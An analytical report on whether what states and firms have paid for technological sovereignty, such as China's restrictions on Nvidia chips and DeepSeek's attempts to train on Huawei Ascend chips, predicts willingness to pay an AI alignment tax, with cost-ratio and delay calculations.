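# What states and firms have paid for control over technology, and what this predicts about paying for AI safety

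## The cost of making AI safe and the cost of technological sovereignty

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, lost performance or delay that comes from making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe. Alignment here means making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Technological sovereignty, a term from another field, is the ability of a state or an organisation to run the technology it depends on without a foreign power being able to cut it off, spy through it or dictate its terms. States and firms have also made sacrifices for sovereignty, accepting weaker chips, more expensive telecom equipment and cloud services, and duplicated data centres.

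Nobody knows how large a safety tax governments and AI developers would pay if making AI safe required a large one. It is easier to find out what they have given up for technological sovereignty, because they have already made those purchases. The question is whether those purchases help forecast anyone's willingness to pay for safe AI, meaning the most an actor would give up for it, even if it never has to give up that much.

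### The safety tax and its forms

The word "tax" is slightly misleading, since nobody levies it and much of it is not money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a web forum long used to debate AI alignment, counts developer time, extra computing and decreased performance as well as financial cost. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the early days of ChatGPT, when Leike led safety work at OpenAI, divides the costs into three types. A performance tax is what a model loses on some task because of alignment. A development tax is the researcher time, computing and payment for human feedback spent aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw trained model into one aligned enough to release.

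Leike also proposed a way to express lost performance as extra computing. If an aligned model scores lower on a task than the unaligned one, it can be given more computing at inference (when running the finished model) until it matches the unaligned model's score. If that takes T% more computing, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100%. Leike's second example was a model that needs four tries on 10% of its tasks, and the post put that tax at 40%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post corrected this to 30%, because four tries on 10% of tasks and one try on the other 90% use 130% of the original computing. The same mistake would distort estimates of sovereignty costs, because only the excess over the alternative counts as a price paid for control.

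In the extreme case that LessWrong labels "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so there is no reason to deploy anything else. AISafety.info's introductory article *What is an alignment tax?* describes the opposite extreme, "Max Tax", as a system that would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be completely useless. Developers would have to choose between an unaligned system and no system. Both pages expect the real tax to fall between these extremes, the only range in which willingness to pay makes a difference.

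The tax can even be negative. Alignment training made early chatbots much easier to use, and Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the aligned models to raw ones of similar size. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* raises the possibility that this negative tax is only temporary. These cases are good news for safety, but they are poor evidence of whether firms would make sacrifices for it, because a firm that aligns its model because customers like the result gives up nothing.

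### Where the idea came from

The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists sources for the term. The earliest is a 2017 page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, now on the Alignment Forum as *Aligning adds time*. It considers only delay, comparing two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer, or at least two years longer if the careless project takes more than four years. If the careless project takes two years, for example, the careful one will normally take at least three.

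Yudkowsky supports the claim mostly by analogy, pointing to space probes that no one can repair after launch, to surgery, and to NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. He gives the figures offhand, and the claim concerns superintelligent systems, so work on today's models cannot settle it. The analogies make it plausible that high reliability takes longer. They are weaker evidence that AI developers will accept the delay, because NASA bears the loss when a probe fails, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on people who had no part in building it.

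Later writers stopped treating the tax as a single number. In Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024), it varies with the technology's capability. The tax is the investment in safety needed to avert the danger at a given level of capability, divided by the total investment in capability. A 10% tax means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability. Some problems have a solution that takes little further investment to reuse once found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. The safety investment needed then levels off, and the tax falls as investment in capability grows. Other problems, such as computer security, keep growing with the technology, so the safety investment needed keeps rising. Cotton-Barratt thinks most technologies will show a mixture, with the tax peaking and then settling at a lower permanent level, and that the peak for AI will likely come when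 systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, a developer's willingness to pay today's tax is weak evidence that it would pay the tax at its peak. Sovereignty costs also divide this way. Replacing a telecom network is mostly a one-off cost, while a more expensive cloud contract has to be paid for every year.

The safety tax can also vary from task to task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) proposes reserving very expensive, heavily vetted AI agents for the few actions that could lead to catastrophe. Making 0.1% of actions 100 times more expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. But the scheme works only if developers can tell beforehand which actions are dangerous, or can confine the danger to a small part of their work.

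### Paying the tax or reducing it

In a talk at the EA Global conference, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano usefully divided the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. His post about the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, dates it to 2019, though writers usually cite it as 2020. A comment below the post notes that the alignment tax applies only to alignment. The EA Forum's summary describes two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get it paid, by persuading individual actors to pay or by helping groups coordinate so that they pay together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align ahead of the rest, or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

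The two approaches meet at a threshold. An actor with a choice builds the aligned system if

safety tax ≤ willingness to pay.

Technical research aims to lower the cost of making AI safe, while persuasion, regulation and treaties aim to raise the amount states and firms will pay for it. Past spending on technological sovereignty could help predict that amount, but nothing in the history of telecom equipment bears on how hard alignment will be.

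An organisation's willingness to pay can change, though. Leike argued that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a rival's model. In such a market, the developer bears the tax and also loses customers to rivals that do not pay it. Standards enforced on every developer would prevent most of that loss of customers. The tax itself would remain, because even a developer without rivals earns less from a weaker model and loses revenue for each day a release is delayed.

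Leike thought much higher taxes were tolerable for AI systems that don't compete in a market. Suppose AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory would cost 1% of the budget for the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might well accept. So the same company could refuse a 10% tax on its product but accept a 1,000% tax on its internal research. Any forecast drawn from sovereignty has to account for this difference, because some of the states and firms that paid for sovereignty faced competitors and others did not.

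### Technological sovereignty

Definitions of technological sovereignty differ mainly in how much independence they require. *Technology sovereignty* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2020), a position paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, defines it as a state's ability to provide the technologies it deems critical, and to develop them or obtain them from abroad "without one-sided structural dependency". The paper rejects autarky, the attempt to make everything at home. *Strategically securing technological sovereignty* (2025), from DLR Projektträger, a German agency that manages research programmes, has a stricter definition. It requires guaranteed access to key technologies at all times, and control of them from research through manufacturing to deployment. In *Technology sovereignty of the EU*, Edler (2024) describes the aim as producing and using the technologies a country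 needs according to its own values and without unwanted foreign interference.

These differences affect how much a country must spend to be sovereign. A country with several dependable foreign suppliers of a component may already be sovereign under the 2020 definition and need to spend nothing more, but under the 2025 definition it might have to build a factory. Two governments that both say they want sovereignty may therefore be buying different things, and their spending does not measure how strongly each wants it.

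Edler and colleagues list three purposes for which a state wants critical technologies. They help it carry out its own tasks, such as defence and administration, meet social needs such as health care and energy, and keep its economy competitive, which includes creating jobs and new industries. A subsidy for a domestic chip factory can serve all three purposes, so counting the whole subsidy as the cost of control would overstate that cost. Similarly, a safety tax should not include the money a firm spends on making its chatbot pleasant to use.

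Stanford FSI's policy memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes AI sovereignty as a formerly niche concern that many countries now share. Brookings' 2026 analysis *Middle power AI agency* attributes this concern to the risk that a country relying on foreign models and cloud platforms will lose practical control over the infrastructure behind its defence, science and industry, even if it keeps its formal sovereignty.

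Four families of cases supply the evidence on cost:

- **Domestic chips:** China's government has pushed Chinese firms to buy home-made AI chips in place of more capable ones from the American company Nvidia.
- **Telecom vendor bans:** The United States, Britain and other countries have barred network operators from installing equipment from Huawei and other Chinese vendors, and have made some operators remove what they already had.
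- **Sovereign clouds:** Governments and companies, above all in Europe, rent computing from services whose ownership, location or staffing should keep foreign authorities out.
- **Data localization:** Some countries' laws oblige companies to store certain data on servers inside the country, even where storage abroad would be cheaper.

### Why the comparison is tempting, and a first reason for doubt

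In each of these families of cases, a state or firm accepts technology that is worse, more expensive or available later in exchange for control over it. A safety tax can fairly be described the same way, because making AI safe can also reduce its performance, raise its cost or delay it. Some of the actors are also the same. The governments that banned Huawei are among those that would have to regulate AI, and large cloud companies also develop or host AI models.

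Sovereignty purchases are also worth studying because there is little direct evidence on large safety taxes. The taxes that developers have faced so far have mostly been modest. We could ask governments and companies what they would pay, but they can promise to put safety first without spending anything. A sovereignty purchase at a known price is firmer evidence of what the buyer values, at least where the buyer had a real alternative.

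Comparing the two costs is difficult because "control" means something different in each case. A state that pays for sovereignty wants protection from others, usually a named rival that might cut off supplies or listen in, while a developer that pays for alignment wants control over its own system. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A country could design the chips, own the data centres and train the model, and still find that the model does not do what its operators intend. It could also rent a well-aligned model from abroad that does what they intend, but the supplier could withdraw it.

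The motives for funding sovereignty and safety therefore differ. Tech Policy Press' *What sovereign AI budgets actually buy* argues that governments should spend their money on bargaining power. It draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who trace such power to holding a position in a network that others cannot leave without unacceptable losses, as Taiwan does in advanced chipmaking. A government that spends for this reason wants an advantage over others, and aligning its own AI system would give it little such advantage. The wish for sovereignty may even work against safety, since a state that fears dependence on foreign AI has a reason to want its own system soon and to resent delay.

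This suggests that sovereignty costs overstate what the same actors would pay for safety. They could instead understate it for an actor that expects an unaligned system to do it serious harm, because a foreign supplier may never use its power. The comparison also depends heavily on whether rivals share the benefits of safety, which we cannot learn from the price of telecom equipment.

### From sovereignty costs to a forecast

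No published study seems to use the costs of technological sovereignty to predict who will pay a safety tax. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises the nearest work, a formal model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author. In the model, competing actors divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. It examines how computing prices affect safety spending, but does not address sovereignty. This report therefore has to draw the inference from separate literatures, one on alignment and the others on chips, telecoms, clouds and data law, and the inference has not received the criticism that an established argument would have.

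The first step is to measure what a buyer gave up compared with the best option it could really have had. China's limits on Nvidia chips are the case for estimating lost capability. The next step is to identify who bore the cost, since the government that orders the removal of Chinese telecom equipment does not necessarily pay for it. We can then use sovereign clouds to check whether buyers got the control they paid for, and data localization laws to see how firms respond when a government imposes the cost on them. We also need to compare the costs that actors accepted with those they refused, because a list of purchases alone would make almost any cost look acceptable. The last steps are to decide whether the result applies to alignment and to test the prediction on safety costs that AI developers have already faced.

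## Measuring what was paid for control

Slower chips, more expensive cloud contracts and years spent replacing a network are hard to compare with one another, and harder still to compare with a safety tax. We need a common measure of what each buyer gave up, and then a way to work out what we can infer about the buyer from that choice.

Alder, an invented company, trains AI models. A foreign cloud company would charge $100 million for the computing Alder needs each year. A domestic one would charge $110 million for the same computing, but no foreign government could order it to cut Alder off.

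### The cost ratio

The cost ratio, k, is the cost of the controlled option divided by the cost of the comparator for the same output. The comparator is the best alternative the buyer could have had, which for Alder is the foreign cloud. Alder's k is therefore 110/100, or 1.1. Leike states a safety tax as a percentage, so a tax of 10% is a k of 1.1 and a tax of 100% is a k of 2.

The ratio k compares what each option costs to produce the same output, so it can differ from the ratio of list prices. If a domestic chip cost as much as a foreign one but did a third of the work, Alder would need three times as many chips, and k would be 3, or a little more once Alder paid to power and house them. k also includes one-off costs. If moving to the domestic cloud costs Alder $50 million and it stays for five years, the move adds $10 million a year and k rises from 1.1 to 1.2. Sometimes no quantity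 of the controlled option can match the comparator's output, and k is then undefined.

### From cost to delay

A developer that pays more for computing and does not raise its budget gets less of it, and so falls behind. Suppose Alder spends the $100 million it had planned to spend. At a cost ratio of k, it gets 1/k of the computing it would have had. Meanwhile the computing used at the frontier, in the largest training runs of the day, grows by a factor g each year. Alder now has what a frontier developer had t years ago, where g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives

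delay ≈ ln k / ln g years.

If frontier computing grows fourfold a year, a k of 3 means a delay of 1.099/1.386 = 0.79 years, or about 9.5 months. A k of 1.1 means a delay of about 25 days.

The real growth rate is somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. For AI models generally, it finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly from increased spending.

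A company worried about the cost of running its models needs a different g. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

| What grows | Growth a year (g) | Delay at k = 1.1 | Delay at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training computing, low estimate | 4 | 25 days | 9.5 months |
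| Frontier training computing, central estimate | 5 | 22 days | 8.2 months |
| Frontier training computing, high estimate | 6 | 19 days | 7.4 months |
| Training computing since 2010 | 4.4 | 23 days | 8.9 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 | 23 days | 8.6 months |
| Raw computing power | 2.6 | 36 days | 13.8 months |

Within the range of estimates for frontier training, the delay depends much less on g than on k. Using the high estimate of g instead of the low one shortens the delay by less than a quarter, whereas raising k from 1.1 to 3 makes it more than eleven times as long. At fivefold growth, each doubling of k adds a little over five months.

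The formula gives Alder's distance behind the frontier. Alder would wait that long to afford the full amount of computing only if its budget grew as fast as everyone else's. If its budget stays at $100 million, Alder has to wait for computing to get cheaper. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If computing per dollar on the domestic cloud grew at that rate, Alder would wait two years and nine months at a k of 3, and about three months at a k of 1.1.

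### Where the conversion fails

Alder might spend more instead. At a k of 3, a budget of $300 million removes the delay entirely, and control then costs $200 million. If Alder can raise only $200 million, it pays $100 million extra and is still ln(3/2)/ln 5 years, or about three months, behind. An estimate that includes both the full $200 million and the full eight-month delay counts the effect of control twice.

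Leading developers have raised their budgets very quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of funding is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. A public laboratory with a fixed annual grant can't raise its budget this way, so the formula probably suits it better than it suits a company that investors are eager to fund.

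The higher price may also apply to only part of the cost. If chips make up 40% of Alder's bill and only the chips cost three times as much, the bill rises from $100 million to $180 million, a ratio of 1.8, and the delay at fivefold growth is 4.4 months instead of 8.2. In general, when a share s of the cost rises by a ratio k, the overall ratio is 1 + s(k − 1). Outsiders often don't know s or how much computing a developer could move from other work into training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measurement of how the company allocates its computing, which is the kind of information an estimate needs.

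If supply is limited, price is no longer a guide. Suppose the domestic cloud has only a tenth of the computing Alder needs and cannot sell it more at any price. The tenfold shortfall then replaces k, so Alder is ln 10/ln 5 years behind, or about 17 months. The gap widens if domestic supply grows more slowly than the frontier. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year and the frontier fivefold, Alder falls about five more months behind each year.

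Chip supply could eventually constrain the frontier too. Epoch AI says the top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI computing, so for now they can grow faster than total supply. Within a few years they may use a much larger share, and their growth would then depend more on chip production. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a k of 3 would mean a delay of just over ten months. The same cost ratio may therefore mean a longer delay later in the decade.

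Better training methods, by contrast, shorten the delay. If they doubled each year what a unit of computing achieved, and Alder could use them too, capability would advance as though computing grew tenfold a year. A k of 3 would then delay Alder by less than six months. Because the formula measures delay in computing, it will normally overstate the delay in what models can do.

### What a purchase reveals about the buyer

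Revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, means inferring what people value from what they choose at a known price. Someone who could have either of two things and takes one presumably prefers it. A single choice like this can only show that the value Alder places on control is above or below some amount.

Suppose the domestic cloud first asked for $300 million and Alder refused, then a year later the cloud asked for $110 million and Alder accepted. Alder's willingness to pay is then between $10 million a year, the premium it accepted, and $200 million, the premium it refused. At fivefold growth, these premiums are equivalent to delays of 22 days and 8.2 months. The range is wide, but we did not have to guess where in it the true value lies.

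Any compensation has to be subtracted from both limits. If the government contributes $4 million towards the $110 million bill, the floor drops to $6 million. If the domestic cloud also offers quicker technical support, the amount Alder would pay for that has to be subtracted as well. If Alder had refused the $300 million offer despite a subsidy of $150 million, the ceiling would be $50 million.

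The ceiling holds only if Alder believed the domestic cloud would protect it. A buyer that doubts the product may refuse it even at a low price and still value control highly. If Alder refused only because it could not raise $300 million, the refusal still puts a ceiling on what it would pay, but a richer company with the same fears might have accepted.

A common objection to revealed preference is that people's values change between choices. Such a change would undermine Alder's range. For example, a foreign embargo on another company during the year between Alder's choices could have made control much more valuable to Alder. Combining floors and ceilings is most reliable when the choices are close in time and nothing dramatic happened between them.

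Economists have drawn this kind of bound from governments' decisions about safety. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied 21 American states that raised their speed limits. Drivers there saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. By choosing the higher limit, these states declined to give up $1.54 million worth of time to prevent one death, so the figure is a ceiling on what they would pay. Their *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* bases this ceiling on the states' voluntary adoption of the new limits.

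They also built a model to estimate the value itself. Its estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise, so the ceiling is the firmer result. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf 2024) also uses revealed preference to estimate a range of values. Standard models give exact values, but critics say they rely on strong assumptions and put unreasonably high values on new options. Purchases of sovereignty are few and varied, so they can probably give us a range at best.

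### When one body decides and another pays

Now suppose Alder's government orders it to use the domestic cloud while the price is still $300 million. Alder obeys and pays a premium of $200 million because the alternatives, such as paying a fine, moving abroad or closing down, are worse. It may still think control is worthless, so the premium doesn't measure how much Alder values control.

The order is still evidence of the government's political will, meaning the costs it is ready to impose and defend. But the $200 million should be discounted even as a measure of that will, because a government may care less about a dollar of Alder's money than about a dollar of its own. If the government gives Alder's losses a weight w, control is worth at least w × $200 million to it. With a weight of one tenth, that minimum is only $20 million. It could be lower still if the government also wanted to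 please the domestic cloud's owners.

We rarely know w, so money from the government's own budget is better evidence. If the government reimburses Alder for $150 million of the premium, it gives up that sum itself and imposes only the remaining $50 million on Alder. If it considers the order but drops it because of the price, we learn an upper limit on its political will and nothing about Alder.

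McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, was similarly careful about whose preferences a choice reveals. He examined how the California Division of Highways selected freeway routes and inferred a decision rule that the agency behaved as if it were following. The rule describes only the agency, and motorists and people living beside the route might have weighed the costs quite differently. The speed-limit figure has the same limitation, because state governments set the limits and drivers bore much of the risk.

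When an order leaves a payer some choice, its spending can still show how much it values control. Suppose the government requires Alder to keep only its customer records on the domestic cloud, and Alder moves its models there too. Alder chose to pay for moving the models, so it values having them there at least as much as the move cost.

### Errors in the figures

Comparing the purchase with the wrong alternative distorts k. Suppose the foreign cloud's government has forbidden it to serve Alder's country, so the $100 million offer no longer exists. Alder's best alternative might then be an older foreign service at $108 million, which would make the premium for control $2 million instead of $10 million. China's purchases of domestic chips raise this problem, because American export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese firms can buy.

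Checking whether the seller would have supplied that buyer, in that quantity, on that date would catch the error. The date matters because chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so computing that costs $100 million now might have cost $149 million a year ago. At $110 million, the domestic cloud is 10% more expensive than the foreign one now, but it would look about a quarter cheaper if compared with last year's foreign price.

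Another mistake is to count announced spending as money already paid. Alder could announce a ten-year contract worth $1.1 billion but keep the right to leave after the first year, so that it is committed to only $110 million. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030. The total is roughly ninety times what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic may well spend it all, but it hasn't yet. A multi-year total or a phrase such as "up to" is a good reason to check what the buyer has actually paid.

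A gross figure includes money the payer would have spent anyway or gets back. Alder's whole bill of $110 million is therefore not the price of control, although news reports often give only the value of a contract. Even the $10 million premium overstates Alder's cost if a subsidy covers $4 million of it. The subsidy doesn't lower the country's cost, because taxpayers fund it. But the country's cost may still be less than $10 million, because some of the premium becomes profit for the domestic cloud's owners. Anyone reporting a net figure therefore has to say whose cost it is.

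Estimates from interested parties tend to err in their own favor. The foreign cloud company might tell legislators that switching would double Alder's costs, while the domestic one might put the increase at 3%. Until invoices are available, the two figures are best treated as upper and lower bounds.

Interested parties can also give accurate figures that leave out the important cases. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released this year used less than 10^26 operations in training. A reply points out that the company's largest models could still have used more. An outsider who treated that figure as typical of frontier models could easily get g wrong.

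Finally, people often say they would pay more than they actually do. If Alder's chief executive tells a survey that the company would pay 50% more for a domestic cloud, that answer does not set a floor of $50 million, as a purchase would. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared stated with actual payments using 83 observations from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35. The mean was 2.60, because a few observations had very high ratios, one of them about 25. Other reviews find larger typical gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 87 studies and puts the overstatement at about a factor of two, while *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 50 papers and gives an average of 3.2.

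People usually say they would pay more than they do, so the chief executive's answer is better read as a rough ceiling than as a floor. Dividing it by two or three may not correct for this, because the gap between stated and actual payments seems to depend on the amount. Murphy and colleagues' results predict almost no gap when the stated value is $10 and a twofold gap when it is $32.50. The highest stated value in their data was $301, so the results give little guidance about $50 million. Murphy and colleagues also found weak evidence that people overstate more when valuing public goods, whose benefits everyone shares. National control of technology and safe AI are both partly public goods.

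## Estimating capability given up: China's limits on Nvidia chips

Alder could choose freely between two clouds, but Chinese AI developers choosing between Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones can get only the Nvidia chips that both the US and Chinese governments allow. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Since 2025, the Chinese government has also kept firms from buying some of the chips that the United States would let Nvidia sell. China chose to give up only the capability lost to this second restriction.

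To estimate how much capability China gave up, we need to know which Nvidia chips a Chinese firm could have had at each date and how they compared with Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese alternative. We also need to know how many Nvidia chips the Chinese government kept out.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend chips

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 for models that nearly matched the best American ones at a small reported cost. It had trained them on Nvidia chips. In April 2025 the US government stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. Chinese authorities then told DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025), which relays the accounts of three anonymous sources. The training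 runs had repeated technical problems, and DeepSeek could not complete a successful one even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to help. It went back to its Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

DeepSeek had hoped to release R2 in May 2025, but its next major model, V4, came out eleven months later, in April 2026. *DeepSeek V4*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that pressure to prove that Chinese chips worked probably caused a failed training run and delayed V4 by months. It also translates reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's staff disagreed about how to train the model, and reports that core researchers left for rival companies. These problems may have added to the delay, so eleven months is closer to an upper limit on the delay that Ascend chips caused than to an estimate of it.

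In the terms of the previous section, k was undefined for this run, because none of DeepSeek's attempts with Ascend chips produced the result. Training on Chinese chips was possible in other cases. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, note that iFlytek reportedly trained a language model entirely on Chinese hardware by January 2024. But of the 130 Chinese language models they examined from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western chips.

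### What each government allowed

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the United States would license H20 sales again. But Chinese officials asked firms to justify their orders, and in September they banned purchases of certain Nvidia chips. By November they had also barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that had received any state money, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025).

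In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of each sale. The H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the most powerful AI chip on the market until the Blackwell generation arrived in late 2024. By May 2026 the US government had licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy it. But every purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*), and large orders did not go through. Disagreements in both countries over the terms of sale had also held up shipments, according to a report carried by GDN Online in April.

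In July 2026 the officials relented a little. They told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other leading developers that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each firm had to state how many it needed and, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), explain why a Chinese chip would not do. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the total might be less than 200,000, while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Their American licences covered up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips kept off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

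By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). On the mainland's unofficial market, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, and its forecast included no further sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

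| Period | Best Nvidia chip the US would license | Chinese restriction |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | None | Pressure on DeepSeek to train on Ascend |
| July to December 2025 | H20 | Firms must justify orders; ban on certain chips from September |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | H200 | No large purchases |
| July to November 2026 | H200 | Limited purchases, approved case by case |

The table shows why we cannot treat the whole period as one decision. When DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend chips, the United States had just cut off the H20, so American policy partly caused the delay. From December 2025, the right chip to compare against is the H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B300, were never legally available to China, so they don't count as capability it gave up.

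### How far DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend chips probably did no more than part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two versions of DeepSeek's V4 model. Huawei claimed only that much, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, and it had every reason to claim as much as it could. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, writes that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend chips. If it had, the penalty for training on them would have largely disappeared by April 2026.

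DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives little information about which chips the model was trained on. It describes tests, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, of a method for dividing work among chips. Its description of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, gives the amount of data and the learning rates but names no chips.

Other evidence suggests that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk concludes that it did, though elsewhere the same article says only "probably". Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on banned Blackwell chips. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reported that, according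 to The Information's unnamed sources, smugglers had taken the chips to China from data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them.

American officials have an interest in making such accusations, and none of these sources gave a name. But STAR Market Daily, a Chinese newspaper without that interest, reported in November that Ascend chips had mainly run DeepSeek's finished models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek very likely did most of V4's training on Nvidia hardware and used Ascend chips for some of the work on the smaller version.

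Ascend chips have since been used for harder work. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that in June 2026 a team from Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train the larger version, V4-Pro. Post-training refines an already trained model, teaching it to follow instructions and safety rules. This was progress, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. The larger test will be V5, which DeepSeek plans to train mainly on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

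### The cost ratio against two Nvidia chips

A chip's arithmetic speed is the number of calculations it can do each second, measured here in trillions (TFLOPS). Its memory bandwidth is how fast it can move data between its memory and its processor. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300 with the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with the faster memory. The B300 costs roughly $40,000 and delivers 0.34 TFLOPS per dollar. The 950DT has no authoritative price, but at an assumed $20,000 it delivers 0.10 TFLOPS per dollar. For work limited by arithmetic speed, k is therefore about 3.4, equivalent to a delay of nine months at fivefold annual growth. At these prices, both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar, so k is 1 for work limited by bandwidth.

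Comparing the 950DT with the H200 gives a very different result. The H200 has the same processor as Nvidia's older H100, with more and faster memory. It cannot use the 4-bit numbers used in the B300 comparison, so we have to compare the chips at 8-bit precision, where the H200 delivers about 2,000 TFLOPS and the 950DT about 1,000. Their memory bandwidths are closer, at 4.8 and 4 terabytes a second.

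Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200, so the best guide is the unofficial Chinese market. If an eight-chip server cost 2 million yuan in late 2025, that was about $36,000 per chip at seven yuan to the dollar. A year later, the price per chip was $107,000. Both figures include the rest of the server.

| Comparator for the 950DT | Price per chip | k for arithmetic | k for memory bandwidth |
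|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $40,000 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| H200, late 2025 | $36,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| H200, October 2026 | $107,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Using the October 2026 price of an H200 understates the cost of control, because the Chinese government's own restrictions helped to make the chip scarce. Both ratios are well below 1 at that price, so control appears to save money, and the cost would appear to fall further every time the government tightened its limits. The late 2025 price is a better baseline, although American restrictions had probably raised it too. If a Chinese firm could have bought an H200 for $30,000, k for arithmetic would be 1.3.

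Real performance also differs from the specifications. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, reached about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's own tests. Their figures imply that a 910C costs about $26,000, so matching one H100 would take $43,000 worth of them. Dividing that by the $36,000 price of an H200 gives a k of 1.2, which means a delay of about six weeks.

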